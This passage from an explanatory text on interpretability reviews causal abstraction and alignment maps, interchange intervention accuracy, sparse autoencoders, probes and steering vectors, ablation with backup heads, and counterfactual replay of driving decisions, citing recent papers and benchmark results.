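*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) learns such a rotation. It selects an alignment map, which links the network's state to the explanation's variables, replaces some of the rotated coordinates with those from a source input, undoes the rotation, and runs the rest of the network. Training keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the rotation so that the outputs match the explanation's predictions as often as possible. The experimenter then measures IIA on new pairs of inputs.

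### An alignment map that can match anything

The definition of causal abstraction does not require the alignment map to be a rotation, or even linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any invertible function, then under fairly mild assumptions every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves the task. With such a map, perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) would not be evidence for one algorithm over another.

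The proof constructs a map that does the algorithm's work itself. For the addition network, a simplified version runs as follows.

1. Each input produces a different internal state, so the state identifies the input. The map can therefore take the state for (2+3)+4, put the partial sum 5 in one coordinate and keep a record of the original input in the others.
2. An interchange intervention replaces the 5 with a 2. The coordinates now contain a partial sum of 2 and a record of (2+3)+4.
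3. The inverse of the map must turn this combination back into an internal state. No input produces the combination, so the map can assign it any unused state, including one from which the later layers output 6.

A researcher could instead use a map that puts the sum of the last two numbers in the coordinate, and choose states that confirm the opposite order of addition. Both explanations would score 100% on the same network.

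The theorem has five assumptions. The set of possible inputs must be countable, as it is for text. Different inputs must produce different states at every layer, and every output must be reachable from every layer. The network must have enough layers and neurons to place the algorithm's variables in the right order. It must also solve the task, because without an intervention the map and its inverse cancel out, so the network has to produce the right answer by itself.

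Sutter and colleagues trained maps to test whether they could be learned, since a map could exist without being learnable. One task was to decide whether two pairs of items are alike, meaning that the items match in both pairs or in neither. With rotations, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for the natural explanation fell sharply in the third layer of a trained network. With a flexible non-linear map, it was almost perfect in every layer. On an untrained network with random weights, the most complex maps reached an IIA of over 80%, although guessing on this yes-or-no task would score about 50%.

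The other task was completing sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm checks the order of the names and picks the one that isn't the giver. Non-linear maps matched this algorithm with almost perfect IIA to untrained language models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models don't learn the task even when fully trained. The algorithm in these cases must have come from the alignment map.

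### Restrictions that make the test informative

The usual remedy is to allow only linear maps. The rotation of the two neurons has a single angle, which must work for all 1,000 possible inputs, so it can't map each combination separately. In experiments by Sutter and colleagues, linear maps came close to perfect IIA only on the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and their scores rose roughly as the model's accuracy did.

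But this restriction assumes that networks store variables linearly, which some evidence suggests isn't always true. For example, language models appear to arrange the days of the week in a circle. A linear map could therefore miss a variable that the network uses. Even linear maps may have learned part of the task, since they sometimes scored higher than the network itself. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) sets a stricter limit, using linear maps that can't magnify the activations.

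Another safeguard is to test the map on unfamiliar inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, its IIA was low. Testing it on new sentences with familiar names had not exposed this problem. Researchers can also train the same kind of map on an untrained copy of the network. If the map scores as well there, the score on the trained network is not evidence about what that network learned.

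Defenders of causal abstraction accept that the choice of map matters. Geiger and colleagues compare the problem to the older "triviality arguments" in philosophy, which hold that a physical system could count as running almost any computation if we could match its states to the computation's states however we liked. They think the question of which maps to allow is best explored in connection with generalisation and prediction. This reply is reasonable, because a map that stores an answer for every combination it was fitted to does not predict what a new combination will do. It also implies that satisfying the formal definition is not enough, and that researchers need to report an IIA score with the type of map and the inputs they tested it on.

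### Results from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller and colleagues' benchmark compares methods on the same models and tasks, and one part of it tests how well they locate a causal variable. DAS learns its directions from the proposed explanation. The other methods start with given units, such as neurons or the features of a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks activations into a larger set of candidate features), and learn which ones to replace. The simplest baseline replaces the whole list of activations at one position in the text.

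The table gives IIA percentages for Llama-3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The first number is the average over layers, and the number in brackets is for the best layer.

| Method | Position of the answer, simple questions | Position of the answer, science questions | Continent of a city | Carried digit in addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (91) | 74 (84) | 75 (83) | 54 (65) |
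| Selected neurons | 66 (73) | 69 (82) | 68 (80) | 47 (58) |
| Selected autoencoder features | 58 (65) | 55 (67) | 64 (72) | 38 (55) |
| All activations | 46 (68) | 47 (72) | 53 (62) | 35 (45) |

In the multiple-choice tasks, the explanation is that the model first finds the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter at that position. To separate these two variables, Mueller and colleagues used source questions with different letters and the answer in a different position. If the answer comes second in the source question, inserting the position should make the model give the second letter of the original question, while inserting the letter should make it give the source's letter. DAS separated the two variables in many layers.

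DAS had an advantage because it was the only method that used the explanation to construct its features. More surprisingly, autoencoder features did no better than ordinary neurons.

No method convincingly found the carried digit. According to the explanation, the model computes 17+25 by carrying a 1 from the right-hand column. If so, replacing that 1 with the carried 0 from 30+47 should change the answer from 42 to 32. The results for Llama-3.1 showed only faint signs of success, and those for Gemma-2 were at chance. The models may not carry digits at all, or they may store the carried digit in a form that linear methods can't find.

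The benchmark also leaves out every case where the model got the original or source question wrong. Its scores therefore provide little evidence about explanations of errors, which people affected by a decision are especially likely to want.

### States that the network never reaches by itself

An interchange intervention uses values the model has computed on real inputs, but it can combine them in a way that no input would produce. When we replaced only the first neuron's value in the addition example, the neurons' values became (−1.4, 6.2). That state corresponds to a partial sum of 2.6 and a third number of 5.8, which is impossible with whole numbers.

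Interventions commonly put a network into unnatural states, according to *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025). Suppose a network's natural states fill a circle of radius r around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and so outside the circle, even though both original points are on its edge. Grant and colleagues prove that enough such swaps will produce a point outside any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the coordinate axes. They also measured unnatural states produced by three widely used methods, including a version of DAS.

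Some unnatural states are harmless. If the next layer multiplies the state by a matrix W, and the unnatural part v satisfies Wv = 0, then v doesn't affect the layer's result. Other unnatural states activate pathways that the network never uses on real inputs. Such a pathway might happen to produce the predicted 6, which would seem to confirm an explanation of how the network normally adds. The change might also leave the tested output unchanged but alter the network's behaviour in untested situations.

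Grant and colleagues reduce the risk by training DAS with a penalty that keeps the altered states close to natural ones. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, the penalty reduced the divergence without reducing accuracy. It makes hidden pathways less likely but does not rule them out.

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, flags an intervention as suspicious if the altered state is at a distance of more than 2 from the average natural state. The distance measure accounts for how the activations normally vary together. The library classifies a flagged state as harmless if the effect on the output is less than 10% of the original difference between the two answers, and as pernicious otherwise. Both thresholds are crude. In a normal distribution with 768 dimensions, the size of GPT-2 small's internal state, a typical natural state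 is at a distance of about √768, or 28, from the average, so without an adjustment for dimension the library would flag almost everything. A small effect on one output also does not show that the network would behave normally elsewhere.

### Statistical guarantees

Researchers usually report IIA as a single number from a few thousand tests. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) treats that number as an estimate of an average over a stated set of inputs and interventions, and calculates its uncertainty. Under a standard bound, about 738 random tests are enough to estimate the average to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, provided the researcher fixes the number of tests in advance. Someone who checks the score repeatedly and stops when it looks good can easily overstate it.

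Asiaee therefore uses *confidence sequences*, which are ranges that remain valid however often the researcher checks the results and whenever testing stops. A version that uses low variation in the scores needs far fewer tests. For a simplified network that reads handwritten digits, it needed 64 tests to establish at least 90% agreement with the original network, while a simpler confidence sequence needed 1,141.

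In the same network, the level of agreement depended on how often internal units were swapped. The simplified and original networks agreed 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. A claim of "99% fidelity" therefore means little without the swap rate.

Two other papers offer guarantees for circuits, which are small sets of components and connections thought to perform a task. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) found that circuits discovered by setting the other components to zero or to their averages often stopped matching the full network when those components took other values. Its own method takes more computation but proves that a circuit matches the network over a continuous range of values. *Certified Circuits* (2026) guarantees that the discovered circuit stays the same after a limited number of edits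 to the dataset.

None of these guarantees would detect a misleading alignment map. An untrained network with a flexible non-linear map could receive a correct certificate of very high IIA. Asiaee points out more generally that the method addresses how accurately we estimate a score, not whether the explanation captures the right causal structure.

### Sufficient and necessary components

A component is sufficient for an output if inserting its active state produces that output in a run that would otherwise have produced a different output. It is necessary if the output would have been different without it. A component can have one of these properties without the other when a network has more than one pathway.

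Suppose a language model has to complete a sentence with "Mary". Component A normally copies the name into the output. Component B also receives the name but copies it only when A does not. The model outputs "Mary" if either component copies the name.

| Intervention on the sentence about Mary | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Active | Silent | Mary |
| Ablate A | Removed | Active | Mary |
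| Ablate B | Active | Removed | Mary |
| Ablate both | Removed | Removed | Another word |

Suppose component A produces a model's output "Mary", and component B takes over when A is missing. A is then not necessary for the output, and ablating one component at a time would suggest that neither matters. But if we insert A's active state into a run on a sentence without Mary, the model outputs "Mary", so A is sufficient.

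Real models behave similarly. In GPT-2 small, a few components called name-mover heads copy the right name in sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. When researchers ablate them, backup heads become active. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested two ways to find eight known backup heads among the 141 heads other than the three main name-movers. Ranking the heads by the effect of ablating each one alone placed a backup above a non-backup only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Ranking them by how much that effect grew after the main heads were removed raised this to 94%.

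*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) explains some apparent repairs differently. A network may contain a counterweight, a component that always offsets a fixed share of the main component's effect. If the main component adds 5 to the score for "Mary" and the counterweight subtracts 2, ablating the main component also removes that subtraction, so the score falls by 3 instead of 5. This looks like a backup switching on, but the counterweight was already active before the ablation. The paper identifies seven heads in GPT-2 small that act as counterweights.

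Searching for backups after removing a circuit is a useful way to test whether the circuit is necessary. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) studied how four models distinguish living things from objects. It removed the circuit it had found in each model, searched again, and found no strong, compact replacement. The paper acknowledges that the search could have missed a backup spread over many connections.

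Methods that test connections separately also miss effects that appear only when several connections change together. In the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, measuring the exact effect of each connection gave excellent circuits for GPT-2 small on the name task, with an error of 0.02, but poor ones for Qwen-2.5, with an error of 0.49. For Qwen-2.5, random circuits had an error of 0.72 and the best method had an error of 0.01. The exact method is slow and used fewer examples, which may explain part of the gap.

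### Claims about a single input

The best-supported claim describes exactly what the experimenter did. For example, the claim "On (2+3)+4, the network would have output 6 if these activations had been the ones from (1+1)+5" is true if the network outputs 6 when the experimenter swaps in those activations. It doesn't depend on an alignment map or any assumption about noise, and it remains true even if the swap puts the network in an unnatural state.

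The claim that the network would have output 6 if its partial sum had been 2 needs more evidence, because it is about what the activations represent. A high average IIA is not enough, since the explanation might still fail for this input. A researcher can test the input by swapping in activations from every source whose first two numbers add up to 2, such as (1+1)+5 and (1+1)+9. Every swap should give 6. If the answer depends on the source, the activations carry something besides the partial sum.

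Pîslar and colleagues use a related idea to find the inputs for which an explanation works. They test every pair of inputs, assign each input to an explanation that predicts the results well, and leave the rest unexplained. In a task with 64 logical expressions, single explanations covered at most half the inputs when the researchers required perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Some combinations covered 75%, and one covered 88%. A statement about the partial result inside the network would be well supported for a covered input but not for an unexplained one.

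A claim about the effect of removing a component is incomplete unless it specifies what the other components do. "Without A, the model would not have output 'Mary'" is true if B stays inactive, as it was in the original run, but false if B can activate in response. The loan example was ambiguous in the same way, because the required salary depended on whether savings stayed fixed or changed with the salary. Here an experimenter can test both versions by letting B run or by holding its activations at their recorded values.

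Experiments on a model's internal state do not show which change to the input would have produced the inserted state. If the inputs are whole numbers from 1 to 10, for example, a partial sum of 5 could come from 1+4, 2+3, 3+2 or 4+1. For a photograph, many different scenes might produce the same internal state, so a claim about the scene itself still needs a counterfactual image.

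## Deciding what an internal feature of a language model stands for

Suppose a language model sorts customer reviews, and a researcher finds a direction in its activations along which positive reviews score higher than negative ones. Swapping activations can show what the model does when its activations change along that direction, but not that the direction stands for sentiment. The test therefore doesn't by itself justify an explanation such as "the model would have sent this review to the kitchen if its sentiment had been positive."

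A researcher can misidentify what an internal feature stands for. Suppose two numbers in the model's state describe a restaurant review. The first is 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one. The second is 1 if the review is about food and 0 if it is about service. The model sends the review to the kitchen if the second number is above 0.5. The researcher knows none of this and has equal numbers of food and service reviews, where 90% of the food reviews are positive and 90% of the service reviews are negative.

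### Probes and steering vectors

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that predicts a label from a model's activations. In this example, a probe that reads only the second number predicts sentiment with 90% accuracy, although it is detecting the topic. A probe that reads the first number is always right, but the kitchen decision does not depend on that number. A probe's accuracy therefore shows that the activations contain information about sentiment, but not that the model uses it.

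A steering vector is a list of numbers that a researcher adds to the activations while the model runs. Researchers often compute it by subtracting the average activations for negative examples from the average for positive ones. Here 90% of the positive reviews are about food, compared with 10% of the negative ones, so the vector is (1, 0.8). Adding it to a negative service review, whose state is (0, 0), gives (1, 0.8), and the model sends the review to the kitchen. A positive service review has the state (1, 0), and the model would not have sent it to the kitchen, though the steering result might lead the researcher to conclude that it would.

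The steering experiment shows that adding this vector changes the decision. But naming the vector for sentiment alone is a mistake, because it also changes the topic.

### Why a sparse autoencoder has no unique answer

Probes and steering vectors usually start from a concept that someone has chosen. A sparse autoencoder instead looks for concepts without labels. It assumes that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, with only a few active at a time. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard training objective:

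minimise E[‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁], where x̂ = Wz + b.

Here x is the model's list of activations and x̂ is the reconstruction. An encoder computes z, the strength of each feature. Each column of W is the direction that one feature adds to the reconstruction, and b is a constant. The second term adds up the feature strengths, so it favours reconstructions that use few features at low strengths, and λ sets the term's weight.

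The first term can't identify the features alone, because the decoder can undo any invertible remixing of them. The second term rules out many remixings, but it penalizes the total strength of the features, and the features with the smallest total need not match meaningful concepts. For example, suppose a positive food review has the state (1, 1). Separate features for sentiment and food each have a strength of 1, for a total of 2. A single blended feature that points in the direction (0.71, 0.71) reconstructs the same state with a strength of 1.41. An autoencoder with room for a third feature can therefore lower its loss by adding the blend. The sentiment feature then stays at zero on every positive food review, so it would be wrong to conclude from the zero that those reviews had no sentiment.

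Different sets of features can also have exactly the same average loss. If a concept's values are spread evenly around a circle, rotating the features within the circle's plane leaves the average loss unchanged. The loss also has many local minima, so two training runs can produce different features even when one set has a slightly lower loss.

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether good reconstruction means that an autoencoder has found the right features. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real data, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered 7–9% of the true directions and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered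 directions were among the most common.

### Different runs and random networks

Researchers don't know the true features of a real language model, but they can check whether a second autoencoder training run finds the same features as the first. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random starting weights between runs. They counted a feature as shared if two separate measures matched it to the same close counterpart in the other run. The runs shared only 30% of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, and 42% of about 33,000 for the much smaller Pythia 160M. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in no other. One such feature responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its nearest counterpart in another run responded to fragments of longer words.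 An older type of autoencoder, trained with the penalty above, learned more consistent features across runs than the newer type, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features.

The unstable features may matter less than their number suggests. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. Most features appeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing unstable features barely affected the reconstruction, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable ones. The unstable features covered much the same region of the activations in every run, although their individual directions differed. In causal-variable terms, the runs seem to recover the same block but not the same variables within it. As with causal variables, a feature that returns in every run may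 still be a blend.

Another common check is automatic interpretability. A language model describes a feature from the texts that activate it, and a model then uses the description to predict where else the feature is active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this check to networks with random weights, which have learned nothing about language. Scores for Pythia 6.9B with random weights were similar to those for the trained model. Scores were near chance in a control that gave every word a new random code each time it appeared. The gap between trained and random networks was wider for small models.

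Features in random networks tended to respond to one word or a few, while the later layers of trained models had features that responded to more varied words. A feature that responds only to "delicious" is easy to describe accurately, so it gets a high score whether or not the network has any general representation of sentiment.

Korznikov and colleagues found a similar problem when they randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the language model. Their constrained autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. For editing a model's knowledge, the scores were 0.73 and 0.72 respectively. However, one of the constraints only kept each direction within about 37 degrees of its random start, which leaves a lot of room for learning in a space with thousands of dimensions. The result is better evidence that high scores are easy to get than that trained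 features are meaningless.

### Learning from pairs of texts

Researchers can use causal representation learning (CRL) to find out which features the data can determine. The activations replace the camera image, and the concepts replace speed and distance. Most of this work assumes that the activations are a linear function of the concepts, z = Ac, a much simpler mixing function than a camera's. But a language model may have far more concepts than activations, in which case nobody can recover all the concepts from z.

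*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* describes a method that recovers only the concepts that differ between paired texts. Nobody has to label the differences or restrict them to one concept. For example, "The soup was wonderful" and "The waiter was rude" differ in both sentiment and topic. The method takes the difference δ between the two texts' activations and solves

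minimise E‖δ − q(r(δ))‖² subject to E‖r(δ)‖₀ ≤ β,

where r is the encoder, q is the decoder, and ‖·‖₀ counts the entries that are not zero. The limit β should equal the average number of concepts that really change. (In practice, training limits the sum of the entries' sizes instead, because a count is hard to optimise.)

The table shows why counting helps by comparing a representation with separate features for sentiment and topic to one in which each feature mixes both.

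| What differs between the texts | Non-zero entries, separate features | Non-zero entries, blended features |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment only | 1 | 2 |
| Topic only | 1 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

If the data contain all three kinds of pair, only the separate features meet the limit. If sentiment and topic always change together, every pair is of the last kind, and the count can't distinguish the two representations. Adding pairs that change only the sentiment still allows one feature to be a blend, so the data must also include pairs that change only the topic.

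With more concepts, the condition is that for any two of them, some pair of texts changes the first but not the second. A pair of texts may differ in nearly all the concepts, provided that each concept stays the same in some pairs. The method recovers the changing concepts, up to relabelling and rescaling, if this condition and the linear assumption hold, the concepts have independent directions, and the changes are varied enough. Each column of the decoder is then a steering vector for a single concept.

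The experiments used activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, and measured recovery by the mean correlation coefficient (MCC).

| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | Best ordinary sparse autoencoder | Probe trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word pairs, two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Truthfulness | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Flattery of the user (sycophancy) | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
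| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The method clearly helped on the word pairs, which the experimenters built to have a few known concepts. A steering vector for turning English into French, learned from words about occupations, also worked on words for household objects, whereas vectors from ordinary autoencoders did no better than simple baselines. On more realistic text the advantage was small. The experiments departed from the theorem by using many more features than changing concepts. In a separate test, extra features lowered the MCC substantially but made steering more accurate.

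### Learning from filtered datasets and from sequences

Someone who cares about only a few concepts can also select texts by those concepts. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) defines a concept as a direction a in an underlying representation Z. Texts with the same value b of that concept satisfy ⟨a, Z⟩ = b, so their representations lie on a flat surface. For example, the representations of roughly four-star reviews would cluster around one such surface for sentiment.

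They prove that identifying n concepts typically requires n + 2 datasets, one unfiltered and n + 1 filtered, even if the mixing function is nonlinear. Five concepts would need seven datasets, whether the representation has ten dimensions or a thousand. For any two concepts, some dataset must select for the first but not the second. This is much less demanding than one intervention per variable, but filtering, unlike intervening, can identify how positive each text is without showing what sentiment affects.

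Their test on a language model is weaker evidence. They assumed that LLaMA, with 7 billion parameters, already represents truthfulness as a direction, and they steered it with a weighted average of the differences between paired true and false answers. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose from 25.7% to 29.5%. An earlier steering method reached 28.8% and changed the model's other predictions less. They argue that unrelated differences cancel out in the average if the pairs are varied enough. In the restaurant example, the unrelated differences don't cancel out, which is why the steering vector was (1, 0.8) instead of (1, 0).

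*LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses the order of words in text to learn relations between concepts. In its model, the strength of a concept at one word depends linearly on concepts at earlier words, on other concepts at the same word and on noise. If each concept is related to few others and the influence of earlier concepts varies enough, the data determine the concepts up to relabelling and rescaling. Under a further condition, the data also determine the causal graph. Training assumes non-Gaussian noise, because Gaussian noise would allow the same rotations that mixed speed with distance.

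The method is fast because its equations are linear. On simulated data, it handled 1,024 variables with an MCC of about 0.9, while one earlier method ran out of memory above 200 variables and another could not go beyond 16. On Pythia 160M, it linked nationality adjectives to the nouns that follow them, and "appeals" to a later "affirmed" in court documents.

These links are plausible, but the guarantee doesn't cover them. It holds only if a linear map can recover the concepts from the activations. That means there can be no more concepts than activations, but the main examples used 3,072 features for 768 activations. The links could also come from the documents alone. A court ruling that contains "appeals" near the start and "affirmed" near the end activates both features, even if neither affects the other. To test for an effect, a researcher would have to change the first feature and see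 whether the second changes.

A what-if question may concern a combination of attributes missing from the data. *Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a general theory of when the available datasets determine the missing one. In this theory, an attribute a, such as a star rating, changes the distribution of the hidden concepts c, which generate the text. The theory compares conditions using the *attribute potential*, log p(c | a) − log p(c | a₀), where a₀ is a reference condition. Suppose we have one-star food reviews, five-star food reviews and one-star service reviews. If rating and topic contribute separate terms to the potential, and the theory's other conditions hold, these three datasets determine what five-star service reviews would look like. If rating and topic interact, for instance because people praise service differently from food, the three datasets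 are not enough.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

In their position paper on Pearl's three levels, Joshi and colleagues point out that even perfect recovery of sentiment would not show that the model uses it. Probes and sparse autoencoders give evidence at the level of association, and steering at the level of intervention, but the claim about sending a review to the kitchen is a counterfactual. Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers should state which quantity they measured, at which level, and which alternatives the evidence leaves open.

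One study examined 186 claims in 50 papers on the internals of models to see how often claims go further than the evidence. It gave each claim one level for its method and another for its wording, though one claim had no method to rate. Patching and steering counted as interventions, for example, while words such as "encodes", "represents" and "the circuit" counted as counterfactual.

| Difference between wording and method | Claims | Share of 185 |
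|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 46.5% |
| Wording one level higher | 76 | 41.1% |
| Wording two levels higher | 23 | 12.4% |

Ninety-nine claims, or 53.5% (95% confidence interval about 44% to 63%), can be read as stronger than their evidence. Such claims were no more common in abstracts than in the rest of the papers.

The annotation is a serious weakness. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, made the main ratings under human oversight. When seven language models rated the same claims from a fixed prompt, the share of claims they rated as having a gap ranged from 34% to 66%, and Claude Opus 4.5 found 42% in this test. Agreement on the level of the wording was 0.56, where 1 is perfect, below the 0.6 threshold that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. The papers were also not a random sample.

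The rules also inflate the count. They treat "may encode" the same as "encodes", and they count "the circuit" as a claim that no other circuit exists, although it can mean the one the researchers found. Reclassifying 12 claims that rested only on such conventions lowers the share to 47%. The meaning of "encodes" is also unsettled, because the paper's own checklist for researchers lists "X encodes Y" as a claim of association. Joshi and colleagues say the audit measures how readers could misread the wording, not whether the findings are wrong. The audit supports the view that the field's vocabulary is ambiguous, but "about half" is only a rough figure.

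### Whether usefulness is enough

Nanda and colleagues (2025) take a more pragmatic view, which Joshi and colleagues summarise and answer. On this view, researchers should choose tasks where success would advance their ultimate goal, and judge methods by their results on those tasks. A direction that helps a company catch angry reviews is therefore useful, whatever its correct name. The results with random networks support part of this argument, since they show that a good reconstruction or a convincing description can prove little.

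Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task tells us about the real goal only if it rules out internal explanations that would pass the test but fail later. For example, a topic detector catches 90% of the negative restaurant reviews in the researcher's data but stops working when the kitchen hires a bad cook. Joshi and colleagues cite evidence that probes built on sparse autoencoder features fail on new kinds of data. They think identifiability theory makes such failures predictable because it specifies which concepts must vary separately.

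The two positions are closer than they sound, because a well-chosen task for a sentiment detector would include praise for service and complaints about food, which is the variation that the theorems require. The pragmatists are also right that the theorems' assumptions are hard to check in a real model, so a test on new data is necessary anyway. But a counterfactual explanation has to meet a stricter standard than usefulness. A company can use a detector without knowing what it detects, but to tell a customer truthfully that sentiment decided the case, it must first rule out that the detector was responding to the topic.

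### Naming single neurons instead

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders largely because single neurons seemed impossible to label. Anthropic (2023) gave the example of a neuron in an image classifier that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and said that many neurons respond to such mixtures.

Later work suggests that neurons are more usable than this. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a language model as sparsely as autoencoder features do, and then used single neurons as the units for tracing circuits.

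But people may not be able to put a sparse description into words. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), automatic descriptions of neurons in an ordinary small model predicted the neurons' activity with 0.565 accuracy, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Accuracy was 0.667 for a much wider ordinary model and 0.866 for a model designed to keep few neurons active.

Working with neurons removes one of the problems, because an explanation in terms of neurons would not depend on an autoencoder's random seed. A trained model's neurons are fixed, so two researchers who study the same model study the same units.

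It is still hard to name what a neuron stands for. A neuron might respond to different concepts on different occasions, like the one for cats and cars, and one concept can be spread over many neurons, as the partial sum was in the addition example. Even a neuron that responds to only one thing can be given the wrong name. A neuron labelled "sentiment" could be responding only to praise for food, so a researcher still has to test the model on a review that praises the waiter.

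## Building a causal explanation of a vehicle's or robot's decision

A driving system's decisions affect its next input, unlike those of a model that sorts reviews. Once the car brakes, its camera films the road from a different position, and the driver behind may brake too. The cause of a decision can also have occurred several seconds earlier, as when a car changes lanes because another vehicle cut in front of it. To say what would have happened otherwise, we therefore have to work out a whole sequence of events.

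### Braking because the brake light is on

Many driving systems learn by imitation, training a network on recordings of a human driver until it can predict the driver's action from the camera image. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of two such networks. One receives images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard masked. Both predict the recorded actions well, but only the second drives well. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, even though braking is what turns the light on. Researchers call this error causal confusion.

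The wrong rule can fit a recording well. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames, with ten separate stretches of braking that last 20 frames each, and a light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier. The rule "brake when the light is on" fails only in the first frame of each stretch and the first frame after it, so it predicts 98% of the driver's actions. But a car that starts with the light off and follows this rule never brakes, because the light comes on only after the car brakes.

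An explanation based on the light has the same weakness. "It braked because the light was on" and "it braked because of the pedestrian" both fit nearly every frame, whichever network is driving. To test which explanation is true of a network, we can switch the light off in one image, leave the pedestrian in place and run the network again. The first network stops braking and the second does not, so the brake-light explanation is true only of the first network. It is also false of the human driver, whose braking does not depend on the light. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) attributes the correlation between the braking and the light to a hidden common cause, the hazard on the road.

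The problem also occurs without a dashboard. In an earlier experiment that de Haan and colleagues cite, researchers trained a driving network in a realistic video game, with and without a record of the car's past positions. The network with the record predicted unseen recordings better. But when it drove, it covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions, though the collision count varied a lot. De Haan and colleagues propose training one network that can work with any subset of its inputs, then intervening to find the right subset. They either ask the expert what to do in situations where the subsets lead to different actions, or let the car drive with different subsets and compare the results.

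Later systems mostly try to prevent the network from learning the shortcut. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) lists several attempts, such as randomly hiding the car's past motion during training, or training by trial and error in a simulator, where the car's actions affect what happens next. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) describes a network that has separate branches for the scene and the car's own motion, and relies less on the car's motion. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), networks still learn that a stopped car stays stopped, or to repeat the last action. Each version of the problem has needed its own fix or costly questions to an expert, and nobody has shown that a fix for one version works on another.

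These methods can produce a better driver, but they don't show why a particular car braked on a particular occasion.

### Replaying the scene with something changed

If a simulator can reproduce the traffic, it can serve as the causal model.

1. Restore the scene to a moment before the decision and its suspected cause.
2. Change one element, for example by making the vehicle ahead keep its speed.
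3. Run the scene forward and let the other road users respond.
4. Compare the driving system's decision with the original one.

The third step requires choosing, as with the applicant's savings, whether the other vehicles keep to their recorded paths or respond to the change. If they keep to their recorded paths, one of them may brake for a car that is no longer there. That replay could still be useful for auditing the driving system, but it does not show what would have happened on the road.

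*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents CEMA, a method that uses many replays for each explanation. In the main example, a vehicle cuts in front of a self-driving car and slows down, the car changes lanes, and a passenger asks why. CEMA rolls the scene back to before the action that preceded the lane change. It then simulates 100 ways the scene could have continued, drawing the other vehicles' destinations and paths at random from the car's own predictions. The car changes lanes in only some of these simulations.

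CEMA describes each simulation by yes-or-no features, such as whether the other vehicle slowed down, and fits a logistic regression that predicts the lane change from them. The features with the largest weights become the explanation, which in this case is that the other vehicle is slowing down. In a second calculation, CEMA finds the purpose of the action by rolling back only to the moment before the lane change and comparing the average rewards in simulations with and without the lane change. Travel time differs most, so the passenger hears that changing lanes gets the car to its destination sooner.

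Correlation is better evidence here than in recordings of real traffic, because the simulator draws the other vehicles' behaviour at random. But CEMA also uses features from during and after the lane change, including whether the other vehicle is slower than the car. Pulling out and accelerating makes the other vehicle slower by comparison, so that feature may partly be an effect of the decision. The simulations also leave out whatever really happened after the rollback point, so they support a claim about interventions, that certain factors tend to make this car change lanes in such a situation, but do not establish what would have happened on this drive.

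The method selected sensible causes in four scenarios, including a lane change before a junction and a merge into a queue. When Gyevnar and colleagues expanded the first scenario to 20 vehicles and 180 features, it still found the same main causes. They judged correctness by comparing the results with expert explanations from the paper that introduced the car's planning software, a paper that some of them co-wrote. The software also plans in named manoeuvres such as "change left", which makes it much easier to explain than a neural network that turns images into steering.

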